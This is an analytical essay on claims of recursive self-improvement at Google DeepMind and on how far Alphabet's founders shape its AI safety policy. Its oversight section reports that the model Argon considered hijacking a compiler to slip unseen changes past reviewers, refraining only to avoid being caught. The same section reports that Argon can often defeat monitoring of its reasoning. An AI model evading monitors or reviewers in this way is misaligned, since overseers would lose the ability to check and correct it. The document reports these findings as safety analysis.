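Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, made a similar point in a podcast published on 16 September. He said the company could already see a loop in which AI systems were becoming more useful for developing other AI systems. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that he pointed to the release of new Gemini versions only weeks apart. He also thought the other leading laboratories were seeing the same thing.

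Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models more often by improving each one less. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, then took only about three months to release the next two versions. Kilpatrick and Brin may be right about the pace, but checking that requires measuring how much the models improve each month.

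People also disagree about what counts as RSI. Reuters defines it as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Google hasn't reached that point, since Brin described researchers and models working together. He was using a looser definition, in which AI helps people build better AI, and Google has met that one for some time. It used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, to improve software for multiplying large tables of numbers, a common step in training Gemini. This made the software 23% better and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

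That saving was small because the multiplication took up only part of the training. The same limit applies to AI that writes code. If programming takes a third of the time in a research project and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole project takes only a sixth less time. Even if the code were instant and perfect, the project would still take two-thirds as long, because people would still have to choose the experiment, wait for the chips to run it and work out what the result meant.

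For self-improvement to speed up, each new model must help more with the next round of research than the last one did. If one model saves researchers 1% of their time and the next saves another 1%, Google has a useful tool but nearly the same rate of progress. Successive models that saved 1%, 5% and then 20% would be far more important, and far more worrying to someone who fears losing control of the process.

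### What Google measured

The Argon safety report includes a new assessment of how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's research. Google found that AI had not significantly sped up AI research from start to finish, and judged the risk from such acceleration to be low for now. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) presents these findings alongside Brin's remarks.

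The assessment draws on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. They can see the whole research process, including delays that a programmer might never notice. But the sample is very small, and the respondents were judging their own employer. They might have exaggerated AI's contribution because they are proud of Gemini, or played it down because a finding of rapid acceleration would call for stricter precautions. Even honest people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without a tool they use every day.

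Google also reported that AI now writes more than 75% of the code Google DeepMind puts into production. That figure may overstate how much of the work AI does, because code can count as AI-written even if a researcher told an agent what to write, rejected two attempts and corrected the third.

The share of changes that staff hand over completely is therefore more informative. Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can examine before accepting. Google DeepMind's staff fully delegated 7.5% of pull requests to agents in April 2026 and 11.9% by September, when people still had to work on about 88% themselves. A person also reviews every change before release, including those an agent made alone.

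The share of requests delegated to agents grew by more than half in five months, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend. Agents would handle half of the requests by around the end of 2027 if the share kept growing by the same proportion, but not until 2030 if it grew by the same number of percentage points. Staff may have handed over the easiest changes first, so growth could slow.

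People still choose research directions, design the experiments and diagnose problems in training. Argon can solve only about half of the tasks in one of Google DeepMind's internal tests. This fits the August findings that Gemini 3.7 Flash also needed human help with whole research projects.

To look for an effect on the models themselves, Google built an index of Gemini's improvement from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month after that, about 30% faster. Google reported that the difference wasn't statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation between models could have produced it.

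The period after April was short. Over six months, the faster rate would put Gemini only about 0.16 points above the old trend, which is less than two months' progress at the old rate. One unusually good model could account for that. The result gives little support to a claim that AI has accelerated research, but it can't rule out an acceleration. This test might well have missed a real gain of 30%, which would be extremely valuable to Google.

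Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. That is plausible, since Kilpatrick had described Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious run of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. But Google had changed several things at once. To isolate AI's contribution, it would have to compare similar research teams with the same number of chips, some using the latest models and others not. A company in a race would be reluctant to hold back half of its researchers this way.

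### Do the two statements conflict?

Brin's statement and the report are compatible if "starting" means only that AI now does a lot of the work of building Gemini, which the report confirms. The report also shows AI doing more of the work on its own each month, as one would expect early in the process.

Brin's account and Google's report conflict if RSI means that AI has already made progress faster. Brin said that internal development was speeding up, and the idea of a cycle suggests that each turn helps the next. Google looked for such an effect and found nothing that it could distinguish from chance or from the effect of more chips. iXBT makes this point against Brin in its headline, writing that Google's report does not show the acceleration. That is fair, as long as readers don't take the failure to detect acceleration as proof that there was none.

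Brin was promoting a new model and the team that built it, so he had reason to describe the future as though it had begun. A safety report has to justify releasing the model, which is a reason to describe the same evidence more soberly. Brin may also have had Carbon and other unreleased models in mind, while the report covers work up to Argon. If those models are much better at research, he could have been right about October even though the report was right about September.

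Vihan Jain, who leads RSI and AI for science at Google DeepMind, offered a more specific sign of change in a post on X. He said RSI speeds up when a team that refines models asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. A team that chooses this on a limited budget must think the model's help is worth more than another experiment. Google could count such requests and publish the numbers, which would be better evidence than a survey of a dozen leaders.

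Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, argues that people use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for very different things. The writer thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. But he notes that the field has long used AI to improve AI, and he fears that people will treat all such use as dangerous. The data from Google DeepMind describe this more ordinary practice, in which agents write code and people decide what to build.

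The same essay describes a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities. METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Google's 30% is lower, but the two figures come from different tests and cover different periods. Critics of the METR study noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Google gave a similar explanation for Argon's strong results.

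Gladstone AI surveyed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report published in the same week as Brin's remarks. According to iXBT, the staff expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months, or sooner if governments didn't intervene. People who build AI know things that outsiders don't, but they are also surrounded by colleagues who believe in it, so their forecast may be wrong about the timing.

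### Who checks the work

Human review is the main reason to be less worried about AI writing 75% of the code. A reviewer can reject a bad change, and the people who choose the experiments can stop any that look dangerous. But reviewers have limited time, and they may approve changes they haven't properly understood if agents produce more code each month and Brin keeps urging everyone to move faster.

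The report also gives a reason to doubt that reviewers would notice deliberate tampering. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without extra precautions, a model might undermine or evade human oversight. According to thezvi, Google also couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the first critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information. That summary didn't include automating AI research among the thresholds.

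thezvi quotes a striking piece of Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, the program that turns written code into software a computer can run. A model that did this could slip in changes that never appeared in the code a reviewer read. Argon decided against it, on the grounds that it would otherwise become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was the right one, but it would be more reassuring if the reason had not depended on being caught.

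Google monitors Argon's written reasoning and actions, and has a team that responds to warnings. It says it avoids training the model against these monitors, which could teach it to hide its reasoning. thezvi notes that Argon can often defeat the monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. He also warns that broad judgments like Google's about automated research work well in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that treats safety as a formality.

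In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach a critical level for AI research, because such models can be dangerous before their public release. The reviews apply only once Google itself judges that a model has reached that level. If Brin was right that Google would soon be a couple of models beyond Argon, its researchers are already building Gemini with the help of models that the Argon report doesn't cover.

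## Do the founders' views decide Alphabet's AI safety policy?

Larry Page's belief in AI helped Google buy DeepMind in 2014. No public evidence shows that either founder's opinions have settled a major question of AI safety policy since then. Executives announced the later decisions, and pressure from employees, governments or competitors is enough to explain most of them. But Page and Brin's votes limit what executives can promise, because the two founders together can block any commitment that requires changing Alphabet's charter.

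### Buying DeepMind

The DeepMind purchase is the clearest case of a founder making a decision about AI, since Page was Google's chief executive at the time. His opinions may also have helped win the deal. According to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Page, by contrast, had been calling AI Google's goal since 2000. The reviewer adds that Musk, who later tried to stop the purchase, may have prompted Google's interest by bragging to Page about his own investment in DeepMind.

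When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it, and Google agreed. Neither company is known to have published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how firmly they bound Google. Page's agreement is also weak evidence that he shared the founders' worries, because DeepMind's best-known program at the time played old video games, and Google gave up almost nothing by ruling out military uses.

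The ethics board, which Musk thought worthless after its first meeting, achieved little. DeepMind's founders instead spent years asking for more independence. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on.

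In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Such a board is a much weaker check than a panel of outsiders, because most of its members work for the company whose plans they review.

Pichai, who was running Alphabet by then, had a commercial reason to refuse, since Google would have paid for DeepMind's research without controlling what happened to it. But Page had been in charge for most of the years since the purchase and hadn't granted independence either. Neither founder is known to have said what he wanted from the talks.

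*Book review* says that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai but weren't active enough in the company to offset his focus on the nearer term. This is one reader's judgment, but it fits the timing, because the talks ended about 16 months after Page and Brin gave up their posts. They still had the votes to replace the board that employed Pichai, but they let the outcome stand. They may have agreed with him or not cared enough to step in.

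### The weapons pledge

Brin's reported support for military work makes Google's pledge against AI weapons a useful test of his influence. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, traces Google's 2018 AI principles to the outcry over Project Maven, the Pentagon contract. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) reports Pichai's promise that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

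Brin and Page both outranked Pichai in 2018. If Brin's opinion had decided the matter, Google would presumably have kept the contract, but it let the contract lapse and published the pledge. This was only a partial defeat for Brin, who had reportedly argued only that the world was better off if armed forces worked with Google. Pichai said at the time that Google would go on working with the military in areas other than weapons. The episode shows that angry employees could move the company further than a founder seems to have wanted, but it doesn't show that he fought them.

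Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave three reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks for it, and democracies should lead in a global competition. Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with a promise to consider whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law.

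In the post, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. This distinction matters because an army can do a great deal with a general-purpose model such as Gemini without asking Google to build anything for it. In 2026, Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini for "any lawful purpose".

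Hassabis was reportedly among those who asked for the military ban in 2014, and 11 years later he co-signed the announcement that ended Google's wider pledge. He may have changed his mind about military AI, or he may have lost an argument inside Google and agreed to present the result.

Politics may have played a part too. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai and other technology leaders attended President Trump's inauguration. Google had reason to want the government's goodwill, since the government was both a regulator and a large potential customer.

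Neither Page nor Brin is known to have commented on the change. In his memo to the Gemini team three weeks later, Brin complained about filters but not about limits on weapons. Judging by his reported view in 2018, he probably didn't mind the change. But a company that wanted more Pentagon business could easily have dropped the pledge no matter who owned its shares.

In the same post, Google also announced a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with stricter procedures for its AI's most dangerous abilities. So Google tightened this part of its safety policy on the same day that it gave itself more freedom over what customers could do with its AI. One founder's attitude to risk would not easily explain both changes, since someone who simply disliked caution would have had no reason to want the stricter procedures.

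### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

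On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further, arguing in an essay that the industry should deliberately slow its progress when safeguards can't keep up. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that Amodei had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

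Google's endorsement came from Hassabis, who wrote in an X post quoted in The Tribune's *Direction is correct* that "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward," though he said the details still needed work. Kavukcuoglu had taken over running the laboratory from Hassabis a month earlier, and Reuters reported that Hassabis's new role as chair would focus on long-term questions, such as how AI could advance science and alter society. His post is therefore good evidence of his own views but much weaker evidence that Google will train its next model more slowly.

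The four laboratories agreed on less than the headlines implied. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that no two of the leaders proposed the same thing. Amodei committed Anthropic to one step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have desks, badges, laptops and the same sort of access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings without Anthropic editing them. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis made no such commitment for Google DeepMind and instead pointed to a plan he had published on 14 July.

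Under that plan, the United States would set up a standards body for the most advanced AI. Industry would pay for it and the federal government would supervise it, much as it supervises FINRA, the organization that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would give the body their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, for ways around their safeguards, and for signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to sell a model in the United States.

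The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if it thought one was necessary. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* took this to mean that Hassabis was open to a mandated pause.

Hassabis's plan is stricter than Amodei's first step in one respect, because companies couldn't choose their own evaluators or leave the scheme once it became compulsory. But it required much less of Google in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outsiders into their offices, while Google wouldn't have to do anything new until the government created the proposed body.

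Accounts of that week's reactions quote Hassabis for Google, and none quotes Page or Brin. No public statement by either founder for or against slowing down AI has come to light. One may exist, since Brin often speaks at small events, but it can't have attracted much attention.

Brin favored speed in all his other remarks that year, at the April town hall and in October. Those remarks don't show that he opposes Amodei's proposal, because he could want Google to catch up while the race lasts and still welcome an agreement by everyone to slow down.

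On 29 September Pichai went to the White House and signed an accord with President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* sets out what the companies agreed to do:

- track their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry;
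- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have independent outside auditors or evaluators check them as well;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of the whole process.

The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures requires a company to slow down. The accord brings Google closer to Amodei's first step, because Google has agreed to work with outside evaluators, but Mint's summary doesn't mention employee-level access or a right to publish. Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls that large companies use, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day.

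Pichai didn't need a founder's opinion to sign. The president had asked, Google's main rivals were signing, and the only enforcement was what Trump called a "morally binding" promise. Staying away would have caused a company far more trouble than taking part.

The promise about the board affects Page and Brin only formally. As Alphabet employees, they can't sit on an independent committee. Alphabet's existing Risk and Compliance Committee could fill that role, but it met only once in the three months after it was created in October 2025. All three of its members also sit on the Audit Committee, which met 13 times in 2025, so they may have little time for AI. They keep their seats only as long as the founders are willing to re-elect them.

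### A shareholder vote on AI

The results of Alphabet's annual meeting contain the only hard evidence of how both founders have acted on a question of AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a company that sells data from corporate filings, counts four shareholder proposals explicitly about AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, submitted the most popular of these, which called for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI.

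A 2025 shareholder proposal on the same subject drew 12.3% of the vote. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the text of what appears to be that earlier version. The proposed report would have covered the risks that unethical or improper use of data posed to the company and to public welfare. Alphabet's board replied in 2026 that its AI and data frameworks already provided comprehensive oversight. The board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal (Alphabet, 2026).

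The table subtracts the founders' 7,480 million votes from the official result, assuming both men followed the board's recommendation. It counts abstentions in the total, as Alphabet does.

| | Official result (millions of votes) | Without the founders (millions of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| For | 1,511 | 1,511 |
| Against | 10,807 | 10,807 − 7,480 = 3,327 |
| Abstained | 52 | 52 |
| Total | 12,370 | 4,890 |
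| Support | 1,511 ÷ 12,370 = 12.2% | 1,511 ÷ 4,890 = 30.9% |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives a higher estimate of 37.6%, because it removes every Class B vote. About 878 million of those votes belong to holders other than Page and Brin, and those holders may have voted either way. On both estimates, most of the outside votes went against the proposal, so the founders didn't overrule the other shareholders.

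The assumption about the founders can be partly tested. All the other shareholders together have about 6,702 million votes. Even if they had all voted against the proposal, the remaining 4,105 million votes against it would have had to come from Page and Brin. Neither man has that many votes alone, so both must have voted against it with at least some of their shares. The same is true of the other three AI proposals, which drew even more votes against.

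That is firmer evidence than an unnamed employee's account of them, but it reveals little about their opinions. Page and Brin sit on the board that opposed the proposals, and directors seldom vote against their own board. Someone deeply worried about extinction might also think a report on training data was useless.

Together, the founders could have passed the proposal. If both had voted for it and no one else had changed their vote, it would have received about 73%. With the support of only one founder it would have failed, receiving 44% with Page's votes or 41% with Brin's.

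### Does founder control protect caution?

Alphabet's board defends the founders' extra votes by saying they give the company strategic flexibility. Applied to AI, the argument is that ordinary investors want quick profits, and that a company whose founders can't lose control is free to do things that pay off late or never. For example, it could hold back a dangerous model for a year without fearing that angry shareholders would replace the board.

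Alphabet's record supports part of this. Google bought DeepMind long before the lab had much to sell. In 2025 Alphabet's "Other Bets", the long shots it runs outside Google, lost $7.5 billion on revenue of about $1.5 billion. Pichai told Kantrowitz that giving resources to frontier AI was "ground zero" for Google, even at the expense of its cloud business. Investors who could threaten to dismiss the board might have tolerated less of this.

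But long-term choices are not necessarily cautious. Every decision in that list was to spend more on ambitious technology, and Pichai gave up cloud revenue to build powerful models sooner. There is no public example of either founder using his votes, or threatening to use them, to delay a model or add a safeguard. In 2026, the outside shareholders who put forward proposals on AI wanted more oversight of it, and the founders voted against those proposals.

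A defender could reply that investors' demand for speed shows up in the share price rather than in shareholder votes. Alphabet's shares fell after the August reorganization, as they had after Bard's mistake in 2023. Founders who can't be dismissed are better placed than most to ignore a bad day in the market. The argument is therefore right about what a cautious founder could do with these votes, but Brin's conduct since 2025 gives little reason to think he is cautious.

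### Two people's opinions

Critics of founder control worry about the reverse case, in which one or both founders hold a dangerous opinion and nobody can stop them from acting on it. DeepMind's founders had a related worry when they argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Page's reported belief that digital life is the natural next step makes the worry more vivid, though Musk is the only source for the worst version of that belief.

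Recent director elections show how little other shareholders can do. In 2025, Page was re-elected even though 19.1% of the votes cast went against him. He and Brin had about 60% of the votes cast in 2026. If their share was similar in 2025 and they both backed Page, nearly half of the other votes were against him. Opposition fell to 2.1% in 2026, and the results don't show the reasons for either figure.

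The founders face other checks. Employees got Google out of Project Maven while Brin was Alphabet's president. Page and Brin can win a vote on their own only if they agree. They also depend on managers and researchers who could resign, as two of Gemini's original leaders did in August 2026.

These checks are real but unreliable. Nearly 600 employees opposed the 2026 military agreement without success. The need for Page and Brin to agree is a check only if they disagree about AI, and outsiders don't know whether they do. Brin's informal power doesn't depend on Page's agreement, because he can steer chips and staff toward self-improving AI without winning a vote.

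The best evidence against the critics is that no one has documented either founder overruling a safety decision. That evidence is limited, since such a case might be kept secret. But much has leaked from Google in recent years, including a memo by Brin and his remarks at a town hall. In those leaks, Brin asks for speed and fewer filters, but never asks anyone to skip a test for dangerous abilities.

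### Is competition enough of an explanation?

Perhaps the founders' opinions hardly matter because any company in Google's position would have behaved in much the same way. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by industry employees with no reason to make excuses for Page or Brin, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it has no founder with a majority of the votes. Meta and xAI are less useful because Zuckerberg and Musk control them. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, a year before Google dropped its weapons pledge. It also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same spring that Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since OpenAI loosened the same kinds of commitment at about the same time without a controlling founder, Page's and Brin's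 beliefs add little to the explanation of Google's changes.

Competition explains why AI companies are under pressure better than it explains how each one responds. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were in the same race as Google, but both promised to let in outside evaluators on terms that people at Google chose not to match. A founder can also add to the market's pressure by telling researchers they are in a final race, as Brin did in his 2025 memo.

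A defender of Alphabet also can't fully rely on both the argument that competition forces its decisions and the argument that founder control protects it from short-term pressure. Alphabet has less excuse than its rivals for giving in to that pressure if the founders' votes protect it, and the votes offer little protection if competition forces its decisions anyway.

Competition explains the weapons pledge and the late safety report better than the founders' views do, and it doesn't require guessing what they believe. It explains less well why Google put so much effort into AI that improves itself. Rivals were pursuing that too, but one of Reuters' sources says Brin personally pushed resources toward it.

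### Why an unused veto matters

Page and Brin could influence a decision without taking part in it. If Pichai thought a six-month delay to the next Gemini model would be wise but expected both founders to object, he might never propose it. There would be no vote and no argument to leak, so to outsiders it would look as though the founders had no opinion.

The lack of any recorded veto is therefore poor evidence that the founders don't matter, and no evidence that they do. Someone who already believes in their hidden influence can see it in every decision Alphabet makes, so the claim needs further evidence. A change in the founders' power would provide a test. If they sold enough shares to lose their voting majority, and Google soon afterwards accepted safety commitments that it had refused for years, it would start to look as if the founders had been behind the refusals.

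Page and Brin's veto is strongest over safety commitments meant to last. Google's managers published the weapons pledge on their own authority and could drop it just as easily. Alphabet could make a safety commitment harder to abandon by writing it into its charter. For example, it could become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the law of Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, such a change needs a majority of all outstanding votes. Page and Brin together hold 52.7%, so they could block it, and a board that expected them to do so would be unlikely to propose it.

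Page and Brin couldn't block a law in the same way. If Congress created the standards body that Hassabis wants and made its tests compulsory, Google would have to submit its most advanced models for testing before selling them in the United States.
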